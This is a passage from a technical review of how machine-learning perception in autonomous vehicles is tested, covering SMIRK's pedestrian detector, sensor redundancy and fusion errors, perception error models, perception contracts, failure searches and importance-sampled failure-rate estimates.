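The autoencoder also removes many correct detections, which the pass marks don't reflect. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, or nine correct detections for each false one. Nearly all the test images contain a pedestrian, so the ratio would be different on a mostly empty road. Of the correct detections it removed, 2,546 (92%) were of one simulated figure, a male road worker. This is probably because his outfit differed from those in the training images, which contained a casually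 dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes. A tester who treated the detector alone as the black box would have found almost nothing wrong with how it handled road workers.

In the running system, once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. One badly timed rejection can therefore cancel braking for a pedestrian whom the detector finds in every other frame, and a miss rate per image can't capture this.

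Borg and colleagues also report that the component located pedestrians to within 12.8 centimetres, with a median error of 1 centimetre. SMIRK's camera has the resolution and field of view used in the distance calculation above, where one pixel corresponded to 5 metres of forward distance at 80 metres. The reported accuracy therefore can't plausibly refer to forward distance estimated from the image alone. It may refer to sideways position, where one pixel corresponds to about 9 centimetres at 80 metres.

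### Results for the whole system

The developers then ran the whole SMIRK system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. In every encounter, SMIRK sent the brake command as soon as the time to collision fell below 4 seconds, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. SMIRK also did not brake for the simple shapes in any of the 13 scenarios designed to provoke false braking.

In one of the collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, which is harder to explain, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16.00 metres per second, which hit them at 15.99. At a combined speed of about 19 metres per second, the gap takes just over a second to close, and a second of hard braking would normally cut the car's speed by about 8 metres per second. Either the radar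 stage triggered the check very late or the brakes responded very late. The delay in the published table runs from the radar's trigger to the brake command and was zero, so the table doesn't show which happened. The component in the safety case met all its requirements, and both possible causes lie outside it.

### Multiplying detection rates

Suppose 1,000 pedestrians step into the path of a car with SMIRK's design. The rates here are illustrative, although the camera's is close to SMIRK's own share of pedestrians detected within 80 metres. The radar tracks 950 of them in time, and the camera component confirms 98% of those, or 931. The car therefore brakes for 93.1% of the pedestrians:

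P(brake) = P(radar detects) × P(camera confirms, given that the radar detected)

Now suppose a worse radar tracks only 700. The camera component confirms 98% of those, or 686, and the car fails to brake for 314 people. The camera's score is still 98%, because it is measured only on images triggered by the radar, which exclude the pedestrians the radar missed.

The requirement for SMIRK's camera detector applies when the radar has flagged an imminent collision with a pedestrian, but the developers recorded the test images from a parked car while the pedestrians moved. Someone who crosses 60 metres in front of a parked car isn't about to collide with it, so the running system would not have sent that image to the detector. The test images may therefore have a different mix of distances and positions from the images the detector would receive in use.

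The system tests included the radar, but they could not show whether it would miss some people more often than others, because Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian, including the child, the same simulated radar signature. They acknowledge that more detailed signatures might have changed the results.

### Sensors that fail together

Some systems use a second sensor as a backup instead of a second check. Either sensor can trigger the brakes, so the system fails only if both miss the same pedestrian. Suppose the radar misses 5% of all pedestrians and the camera misses 2%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.1% of pedestrians. But if the radar also misses everyone the camera misses, the figure is 2%, which is twenty times higher. A tester can't determine which is true from the two separate miss rates. In SMIRK's design, both sensors have to succeed, so the overlap makes proportionally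 much less difference. With the same two rates, the car brakes for between 93% and 95% of pedestrians.

Independence would be very useful to testers. To show that a backup system misses at most one pedestrian in a million, they could show that each sensor misses at most one in a thousand, which takes far less data. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether neural networks meet this condition. They trained networks to classify small images, such as handwritten characters, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even among the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.6. If each of two networks fails with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

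p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at one in a thousand and ρ at 0.6, both fail about 600 times in a million instead of once.

The correlation of 0.6 comes from pairs of networks doing the same task on academic datasets, so it is a poor estimate for a radar and a camera, which measure different things. Gottschalk and colleagues also gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits to roughly imitate different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to save as much test data as independent errors would. Special training could bring the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. A real radar and camera can also fail for the same reason, such as heavy rain that weakens both or a parked van that hides a child from both.

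*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that merging all the sensors into one picture of the world gives overlapping coverage but not independence. It proposes separate channels instead, each able to keep the car safe on its own. Testers could then examine each channel separately, but they would still have to run them on the same scenes to count how often they fail together.

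### One box around both sensors

Fusion merges data from several sensors. Testing a fused radar and camera system as a single black box captures shared causes of failure and interactions between the sensors, because both receive the same scene and the test evaluates only their combined output. However, failures are hard to trace to their source.

*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated crash involving openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in which a cyclist cut in front of the car and the car hit them. The system's internal signals showed the cause, which could not be found from sensor data and brake commands alone. The cyclist was 2.9 metres ahead and the radar reported 3.9 metres, which was accurate enough to be useful, but the camera software reported very low confidence that anything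 was there. Except at low speed, openpilot's fusion rules treated the road as empty unless the camera's confidence exceeded 50%, so the system ignored the radar and the car accelerated.

To find more such cases, the team searched for scenarios in which the car crashed although at least one sensor had been nearly right. They then replayed each crash, changing only the fusion rule so that it always chose the sensor closest to the truth. If the crash disappeared, they blamed the fusion. They found more than 150 of these errors across two fusion methods. The test works only in simulation, where the true position is known. The blame is also partly a matter of definition, since a camera detector that recognised the cyclist would have prevented the crash too.

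Fusion can also hide a fault that has not yet caused a crash. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that fusion methods can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car with a failing radar may therefore pass every test because its camera compensates, then have no backup when the sun blinds the camera. Their software adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to camera, lidar and radar data, so a tester can degrade one sensor at a time and see how much the final output depends on it.

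Testing the sensors separately has the opposite weakness, because it can miss errors that appear only when their outputs are combined. Suppose a camera has turned by one degree on its mount. Its bounding boxes still fit the objects in the image, and the radar's tracks are still accurate, so each sensor passes its own test. But their position estimates for an object 40 metres ahead now differ by 0.7 metres, and the fusion software may treat one pedestrian as two objects or fail to match the two detections at all. Salay and colleagues make the assumption behind such tests explicit. Their safety claim for one perception component holds only if every other component works as designed, though a developer can replace this condition with an assumed failure rate.

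### A steering network has no place to cut

Where a tester can cut the pipeline depends on its design. In openpilot, the radar and camera software each produce an estimate before fusion, so the tester can compare the two. Zhong and colleagues contrast this with low-level fusion, which combines the raw data before object detection. That leaves no separate radar result to check. The tester can still cut the pipeline later, at the fused object list. Some teams also replace the sensors and perception software at this point with a statistical model of those components' errors.

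A steering network like PilotNet has no object list to check. The tester can still widen the black box to include the image processing before the network or the controller after it. Inside the network, each layer passes on thousands of numbers, but no designer decided what they should mean, so there are no correct values to compare them with. If the car drifts out of its lane where the paint has worn away, the tester of a modular system could check whether the lane detector put the line in the wrong place or the controller steered badly even though the line was correct. With PilotNet, the tester knows only that the steering angle was wrong.

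## Replacing perception with a model of its errors

In a modular pipeline, a tester can also remove the sensors and perception software from the test. A simulator already has the position of every car and pedestrian, so it can pass that list straight to the planner. Such tests run fast, but they give the planner better information than any real car could. *Patronus* (2026), which tested a planner this way, gives the example of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, who would be on the planner's list but whom a real vehicle would not detect. The paper therefore treats its scores as an upper bound on what the planner could achieve with real sensors.

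The alternative to modelling perception errors is to simulate the sensors in full and run the real perception software on the result. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, explain why the developer Five AI looked for a less demanding method. The simulator has to reproduce how surfaces reflect light and radar, large networks then have to process the output, and the quality still depends on how realistic the simulator is. A perception error model is a compromise that takes the simulator's true list of objects and adds the kinds of mistakes that real perception makes.

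### The true world plus an error

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define the model as

PEM(W) ≈ P(S(W)) = W + E

where W is the true set of surrounding objects, S is the sensors, P is the perception software and E is the error they make together. The planner, or driving policy, sees only W + E, so the car's response is R = DP(W + E). The plus sign is shorthand, since missing a pedestrian removes an entry from the list.

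The tester treats the sensors and software as one black box and needs only examples of what was there and what the software reported. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) aims to model the uncertainties rather than find a better model of the input-output mapping.

A full model covers four things:

- Detection: whether an object appears in the list at all.
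- Parameter error: how far its reported position, size or speed is from the truth.
- Position and conditions: how both depend on where the object is, how much of it is hidden, and the light and weather.
- Persistence: how an error in one frame affects the chance of an error in the next.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted such a model to nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each, in which people have marked the true objects twice a second. They proceeded as follows:

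1. They replayed the recordings through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and saved the object lists it produced.
2. They matched each true object to a reported one, allowing at most 10 metres between them.
3. They grouped the objects by position, using 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings around the car, and by four levels of visibility.
4. For each group, they estimated two probabilities: that a detected object stays detected, and that a missed object is detected at the next step. Five more numbers describe the average and spread of the errors in distance and angle.
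5. They smoothed the estimates, so that groups with little data take values close to those of their neighbours.

In a simulation, the model first decides whether the planner sees each object, then shifts the position of those it sees.

The matching rule affects what the model can reproduce. If Apollo reports a car 11 metres from its true position, the procedure counts a miss, and the misplaced car disappears because the model never adds false objects. The planner in the simulation then faces an empty road, while the real one would face a car in the wrong place. Models in this research commonly omit false positives. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025), which models lidar detection for traffic simulation, also leaves them to future work. Such models can't be used to test for needless braking, the error that SMIRK's developers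 considered worse than a missed pedestrian.

Some researchers choose the errors instead of fitting them to data. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies set amounts of distortion to the object list that perception passes to control, and *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) analyses controllers under random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. Chosen errors can show what a planner can tolerate, but estimating how often such errors occur requires data from real perception.

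### Three sensor setups in three scenarios

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model for Apollo with only a front camera, one with only lidar, and one with camera, lidar and radar. They connected each model to Apollo's planner in a driving simulator and ran three scenarios 500 times each. In one, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. In another, the car approaches a vehicle moving at 7 metres per second. The third combines the two. The table shows how often the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as severe as a collision.

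| Sensors | Pedestrian | Slower vehicle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it failed because its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision. A tester who compared only detection rates would have rated the three setups as similar.

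Piazzoni and colleagues conclude that the combined scenario is safer because two potential obstacles make the car drive more slowly. That holds in comparison with the pedestrian scenario, but the difference between 61.6% and 59.0% could be due to chance with 500 runs. Zero failures in 500 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

The camera result may partly come from the error model. In that model, whether a pedestrian is detected depends on earlier steps, but the position error is drawn anew at every step, so the pedestrian can appear to jump. Real camera errors, such as those from a tilted camera, are often steadier. Jumps make it hard to estimate a pedestrian's speed, while a steady error mostly affects the estimated distance.

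Piazzoni and colleagues rightly consider an error model valid only if the car behaves comparably with the model and with real perception. For a model fitted to real recordings, checking this requires physical tests. They suggest comparing the size and distribution of the errors as an easier check, but consider it less effective.

### Why the length of a gap matters

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car is in danger if it misses ten frames in a row, which is one second at ten frames per second. If the misses are independent, the probability that ten given frames are all misses is

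0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

Now suppose that after each miss the probability of another is 0.9. The first frame is a miss with probability 0.1 and each of the next nine with probability 0.9, so the result is

0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%.

The overall miss rate can still be 10% if only 1.1% of detections are followed by a miss. A gap of at least ten frames would begin about once in 35 years of continuous operation if misses were independent, but about every 26 seconds if they were persistent. A test that scores frames one at a time gives both detectors the same result.

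Misses do persist in real driving. In road tests described in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a person partly hid a stop sign from an approaching car. The car detected the sign late, after an initial period in which the predictions agreed that there was no sign. SMIRK's rule that a rejected object stays rejected is an extreme case, because after one rejection the probability of another miss is 1.

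Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how perception errors affect a planner by separately varying the miss rate and the length of the gaps in detection. When Apollo followed another vehicle, the share of runs without a collision rose until the detection rate reached about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short.

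Short interruptions can still be dangerous. In another test, the car detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but its tracker sometimes failed to match the pedestrian to earlier detections. As the probability of this failure approached one half, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The planner can respond to a vehicle ahead using almost nothing but its position, because the vehicle is already in the car's path, but for a pedestrian about to step into that path it also needs the direction of movement.

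The fitted value of persistence depends on the time between labels. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, or five frames at ten frames per second. For the persistent detector above, the probability of a miss half a second after another miss is about 0.6, compared with 0.9 from one frame to the next. If a tester fits 0.6 from the labels and applies it to every frame, the estimated probability of ten misses in a row falls from 3.9% to 0.1%.

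For PilotNet, the tester can apply the same approach to the steering command, describing it as the correct angle plus an error that depends on the car's position, its speed and the light. The tolerance for the average error over about nine commands is 0.84 degrees. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.84 degrees, and each is independent of the others, they mostly cancel out and the average exceeds the tolerance in about 0.3% of nine-command stretches. If one error persists through all nine commands, the share rises to 32%.

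### Estimating a very rare crash

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) use an error model to estimate a crash probability too small to measure by ordinary simulation. In their scenario, a car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h and must brake when the car in front stops. They count a gap of less than two metres as a crash.

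The detector was YOLOv3, an earlier version of the network in SMIRK, trained on real traffic images. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted a small network to YOLOv3's results on 37,498 labelled objects. The small network predicts the probability that YOLOv3 detects an object, given the object's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. They used importance sampling, which makes misses more common in the simulation and corrects for this when calculating the result. Over ten rounds of 100 runs, the method learned to add misses mainly when the cars were close enough for a miss to matter.

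Ordinary simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The adapted version produced 52 crashes in its final 100 runs. From these, Innes and Ramamoorthy estimated a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per run, with a standard error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Making the detector miss half the time produced more crashes, 77 in 100 runs, but they came from sequences so unlikely that the estimate was about 10⁻⁴⁸.

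The method finds crashes efficiently, but the accuracy of its estimate is limited by the error model, which samples each frame independently of earlier misses, given the position and the other inputs. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate how rare failures can be with a detector that misses 1% of images and must miss 20 in a row to cause a crash, which gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ if misses are independent. If each miss were instead followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability of a crash would be about one in 740.

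They acknowledge that the inputs leave out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. These usually stay the same throughout an approach, so they can cause a series of misses. If glare blinded the detector throughout one approach in a million, the crash probability would be at least one in a million, or 200 million times the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. That estimate therefore describes the error model and can't serve as a crash rate for the detector.

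### Radar models, calculated and learned

A tester can also replace only the radar and keep the clustering and tracking software that follows it. Ray tracing simulates the radar's physics by treating radio waves as bundles of rays and calculating how they bounce off the scene. It can reproduce reflections and ghost objects. However, *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2020) reports that it needs detailed shapes and materials for all surrounding objects and is often too slow for real-time tests.

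An early alternative was to learn the radar's behaviour from recordings. *Deep Stochastic Radar Models* (Wheeler, Holder and colleagues, 2017) trained a network that takes a map of road and grass, a list of objects and random noise, and outputs a 64 by 64 grid of signal strengths by distance and direction. Because of the noise, the same scene can produce different readings, as it does with a real radar. Part of the training used a second network to distinguish real readings from generated ones, which discouraged the model from blurring several possible echoes into one average.

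The dataset contains 47,359 frames recorded on a German airfield in sunny weather, with targets including a Volkswagen Golf and a car-sized bag of packing pellets. On frames kept out of training, the best version of the model had an error of 21.95, against 42.20 for a simple bell-curve model. It also placed false echoes at the grassy edge of the runway, where the real radar had them.

However, Wheeler and colleagues chose the test frames at random from the same drives as the training frames. At 12.5 frames per second, most test frames were less than a tenth of a second from a nearly identical training frame, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would work on a new road. The model also leaves out relative speed, which a system like SMIRK needs from its radar. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the greatest limitation may be generalising to more complicated surroundings.

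Validation has since advanced, but mostly by measuring how closely simulated data resemble real data. In 2020, Ngo and colleagues wrote that there was no generally accepted way to validate a radar model. They argued that comparing outputs directly is necessary but not sufficient, because a crude model may still lead the algorithm that processes its output to nearly the same result.

A year later, Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *Deep Evaluation Metric*, trained a network to tell real radar points from points simulated by simplified ray tracing. If the simulation were perfect, the network would do no better than chance, or about 50% accuracy. It reached 82% on test data. On a drive kept out of training and testing, it recognised 92% of the real point clouds and 89% of the simulated ones. The simulation was therefore clearly distinguishable from real data even for a single car on an empty test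 site, but this does not show whether the differences would change how a vehicle drives.

*Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) reports that detectors trained only on real radar data performed stably on its simulated data, and that adding simulated data to the training set improved them. This is good evidence that the simulated data are useful for developing detectors. Safety testing would still require comparing how the car behaves with simulated radar and how it behaves with real radar, as Piazzoni and colleagues require for error models.

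### Perception contracts

A perception contract gives a set of allowed estimates for each true situation. Simulation with an error model produces a failure rate, but a contract can support a proof that the car stays safe whichever allowed estimate the perception software returns.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the formal definition. Let x be the car's true state, such as its position and heading, and e the conditions, such as light and fog. Perception returns an estimate h(x, e), the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and f gives the car's next state. Let R be a set of safe states, such as positions and headings from which the car can stay in its lane. The contract M assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each state and must meet two conditions:

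- Conformance: for every x in R and every e in the stated range of conditions, h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x in R, the next state f(x, g(y)) is also in R for every estimate y in M(x).

If both hold and the car starts in R, it never leaves R.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) builds such abstractions for a car that uses a camera to keep its lane. Unlike PilotNet, this system separates perception from control, so a model can replace the perception part alone. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, other software computes the cross-track error and the heading relative to the lane, and a short formula turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Hsieh and colleagues ran the perception system on simulated scenes to find its typical estimate for each true position. They then found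 the largest set of errors around that estimate that still kept the car safe, and confirmed the car's safety under those errors with a program-checking tool.

The allowed errors need not be symmetrical. Suppose the car is 40 centimetres left of centre. If perception estimates 60 centimetres to the left, the car steers back more sharply than necessary, which may be fine. If it estimates 10 centimetres to the right, the car steers further left, towards the line. The requirement on perception comes from the lane's width and the controller, so it doesn't depend on specifying what a lane looks like in pixels, which nobody can do.

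Correctness can be proved because the controller is ordinary code and the car's motion follows known equations. Conformance depends on the network and on every image it might receive, so Hsieh and colleagues measured it on samples rather than trying to prove it. More than 90% of the network's estimates matched the abstraction in some conditions, but the match was poor in other parts of the state space. Even at a 90% match, one estimate in ten falls outside the set the abstraction allows, and the proof does not apply there.

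A moving car's controller has no access to the true state x, so it can't look up M(x). Miao and colleagues reverse the contract: they work out all the true states that could have produced a given estimate, then let the controller act on the riskiest. They tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather and road scenarios. Of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, the correction made 33 safe and added 2.8% to the average completion time. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the set of states derived from the contract, which they had learned from data, did not always contain the true one.

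*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested a similar idea on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. A small network turned each position estimate into a region that should contain the pad. If the region was too large, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, compared with one in ten when it used every estimate as given.

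They then made the camera images arrive later than in the training data, without changing the camera, the pad or the room. As the image buffer grew from one frame to five, the share of regions that missed the pad rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. The 0.19% can't be exact if each test had about 300 measurements, as they report, because a single miss would be 0.33%, but the increase is clear. A car could break its contract in the same way if a software update slowed its computer.

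### Probabilistic proofs and new conditions

A contract treats an error that happens once in a million frames like one that happens in every frame, since both must lie inside the set. A probabilistic model uses the frequencies as well. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine such a model with a check on whether it still applies in a new environment. Their method has three steps:

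1. Abstract. Divide the possible states into small tiles and count how often perception returns each estimate in each tile. Because the counts come from a limited sample, replace each probability with a range that should contain the true one.
2. Verify. Use a program called a model checker to find the least favourable probabilities within those ranges. This gives a minimum probability, 1 − β, that the system meets its safety requirement.
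3. Validate. Collect new data in the place of use and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there still fall within the old ranges.

The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simple simulated tasks, neither involving a road vehicle. In one, an agent had to reach a point without hitting a barrier. It always succeeded in the original environment, but the model checker guaranteed a success probability of only 0.58. The guarantee is cautious and depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed probability rose from 0.036 with tiles one unit wide to 0.9998 with tiles half a unit wide. Smaller tiles require a larger number to cover the same space, and that number multiplies with every quantity added to the state. This makes the method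 hard to scale from an agent with two coordinates to a car in traffic.

The validation step clearly separated the original environment from ten altered ones. Confidence that the old model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original environment and zero in the altered ones, where the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. But these changes were large, and Peper and colleagues excluded smaller ones because they could not firmly classify them as inside or outside the model. Gradual changes, such as slowly fading lane markings, may fall into this excluded range.

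The reported confidence is also the median over all tiles, chosen because tiles with little data gave unstable results. Up to half the tiles can therefore have a worse fit than the median indicates. For a lane-following car, the tiles near the edge of the lane matter most, and a car that usually drives well rarely enters them.

The methods rely on different assumptions about new conditions. An error model fitted in Boston and Singapore gives the right failure rate elsewhere only if perception makes the same errors there equally often. A contract can still hold if the frequency of errors changes, but every new error must stay inside the contract's set. Peper and colleagues' method measures whether its assumption holds, but this requires recordings from the new environment together with the true states. To check the assumption for a lane-following car in low winter sun, someone has to drive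 in those conditions with equipment that measures the car's real position in the lane.

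## Finding failures and estimating their rate by running the module

Testers must choose which scenes to run, whether the simulator renders camera images or uses a perception error model. A lane-following network could drive thousands of ordinary kilometres without trouble and still fail on one foggy bend, so many testers use an algorithm to find scenes in which the car fails. In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Corso likens this to a video game played in reverse, where the algorithm is the player and wins when the simulated car crashes.

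### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues set out the formal problem. The tester controls the disturbances x, such as the shape of the road, the fog and the angle of the sun. These can be fixed for a whole run or change at every time step. The simulation turns x into a trajectory

s = f(x)

which records the state of the car and its surroundings at each moment. Here f covers the vehicle and the road as well as the network. A safety property ψ states which trajectories are acceptable. For the lane follower, s satisfies ψ if the cross-track error stays below 0.668 metres throughout the run. The tester can then take on three tasks:

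- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
- Most-likely failure: among all such x, find the one with the highest probability p(x).
- Failure-rate estimation: calculate the probability P that f(x) violates ψ when x occurs as often as it does in real driving.

Falsification needs only a range of allowed settings, but finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate also need p, a model of how common each setting is. Suppose the car leaves its lane in thick fog on a tight bend, which occurs on one drive in 100,000, and in light fog with a low sun, which occurs on one drive in 500. Falsification may return either failure, while a search for the most likely failure returns the light fog. Neither gives the total failure rate, which also includes rarer failures. If there are 100 of these, each occurring on one drive in 10,000 and no two on the same drive, together they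 affect one drive in 100, five times as many as the light fog does.

### A search on the lane follower

Random scenes are a slow way to find rare failures because nearly every run ends in a pass, and a pass gives no hint of where to look next. Testers therefore score each run by how close it came to failing. For the lane follower, the score can be the smallest remaining margin:

margin = 0.668 − (largest cross-track error in the run)

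A negative margin is a failure. Ghalan and colleagues tested the network in laps on a simulated arterial road. They had trained it on all four conditions, and it passed in each.

| Condition | Largest cross-track error | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.30 m | 0.36 m |
| Clear | 0.40 m | 0.27 m |
| Fog | 0.59 m | 0.07 m |
| Low sun | 0.67 m | less than 0.01 m |

With low sun, the car used up its whole allowance to within rounding, so a search should look there first. The following search varies three settings, with made-up numbers:

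1. Set the ranges: a bend radius of 25 to 200 metres, fog from none to full strength, and a sun between 0 and 60 degrees above the horizon.
2. Pick 20 combinations at random, drive each one and record the margin. A 100-metre bend with light fog and a high sun might leave 0.41 metres, and a 40-metre bend in half-strength fog with the sun at 10 degrees only 0.12 metres.
3. Keep the combinations with the smallest margins.
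4. Propose new ones by mixing them, for example taking the bend from one and the weather from another, and by changing each value slightly. The second combination might become a 36-metre bend with the sun at 7 degrees.
5. Drive the new combinations and repeat from step 3 until a margin is negative or the time runs out.

This is an evolutionary algorithm, one of several optimisation methods that need only a score for each run. Another is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the margins recorded so far and uses it to choose the next run. It is useful when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

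All these methods can miss the worst setting if it is not near any of the bad ones found so far. It may also lie inside a range instead of at an end. For a second network, trained only in clear weather, Ghalan and colleagues calculated how far fog would pull the steering to one side along the arterial road. The pull was 69% of the tolerance in full-strength fog but 101% at 41% strength. A tester who tried only clear weather and full fog would have missed this peak. The figures come from blends of clear and foggy images, and nobody drove the car at the intermediate strength. Ghalan and colleagues say the peak explains why this network left its lane on every foggy lap. That can't be the whole explanation, because they drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated pull was within the tolerance.

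Optimisation also becomes difficult when disturbances change during the run. If a tester can choose among ten gusts of side wind at each of 50 time steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for picking disturbances one step at a time based on the simulation's current state, and rewards choices that lead to failure. In a version called adaptive stress testing, the reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a failure that takes three gusts with a probability of 0.1 each, or 0.001 together, scores better than one that takes a single gust with a probability of one in a million. The policy therefore tends towards the most likely failure. Corso and colleagues warn that this kind of training can take many runs and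 be hard to get right. The training usually needs the simulator's state at each step but not the driving network's internals, so the network is still a black box.

Recent tools have better ways of choosing which scenes to test. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, predicted the car's possible next positions during a run to spot near misses, then tried small variations of those scenes. They found 129% more failures than a random approach and 38% more than an existing failure predictor, on both end-to-end and modular systems. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimated which surrounding vehicles most affected the behaviour of Baidu's Apollo and changed those first. Their tool needed an average of 32 scenes to find its first critical one, compared with 72 for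 the best alternative. It also found 98 distinct violations to the alternative's 42, but this comparison favours the tool because its search aimed to increase the same measure of distinctness.

### Failures that depend on the simulator

A car can fail in a simulation because of the simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, give the example of a 70-metre road with three bends, where a car driven by the same lane-keeping network stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others.

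MultiSim searches for roads that are difficult for a lane-keeping network. It runs every road in two simulators, scores it by the largest cross-track error, and favours roads on which the simulators agree. It was compared with searches that used one simulator, on three networks, one of them based on PilotNet. A selection of the failures from each search was rerun five times in simulators that the search had not used, and a failure counted as valid only if the car failed every time. Of the selected failures, 70% were valid for MultiSim and 47% for the single-simulator searches. Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and needed confirmation in only one more, while the others needed it in two. All three simulators also showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, so even a valid failure may not occur on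 a real road.

Running every test in several detailed simulators takes a long time. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) combined a slow, detailed simulator with a fast, simple one that gives the driving system the true positions of objects. They ran 592 scenes in both and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would give the same verdict. During a search, SimFusion uses the fast simulator if the classifier is confident that they will agree, and the detailed one otherwise. The table shows, for two modular driving systems, the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. Both methods had the same amount of time.

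| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 76 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 16 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures with 31% fewer detailed runs. These figures exclude preparation, which took 7.4 hours for one of the two systems, though later searches can reuse the classifier.

The method is better at finding failures than at showing that a scene is safe. The two simulators produced the same result on 78.5% of scenes for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but that result was nearly always a pass, and both showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenes. Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of scenes that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the highway scenario.

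In the pedestrian scenario, 60% of SimFusion's runs ended in failure. The search picks difficult scenes on purpose, so this is not an estimate of how often the driving system would fail in traffic.

### Estimating a failure rate

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to draw N scenes at random from p and calculate the fraction in which the module fails. For a rare failure with probability P, the relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(NP). Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 1% would take 10¹⁰ simulations.

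Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing scenes from another distribution q, under which failures are more common. It then corrects for the change by giving each failure a weight:

estimate of P = (1/N) × (sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs i that failed)

Suppose thick fog occurs on one drive in 1,000, and the lane follower leaves its lane on 10% of foggy drives and on no others. The true failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 random drives, the tester has a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. Now suppose the tester puts thick fog in half the drives. About 50 of the 500 foggy drives fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is

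50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

with a standard error of about 14%. Random drives would have needed about 526,000 runs to be as accurate.

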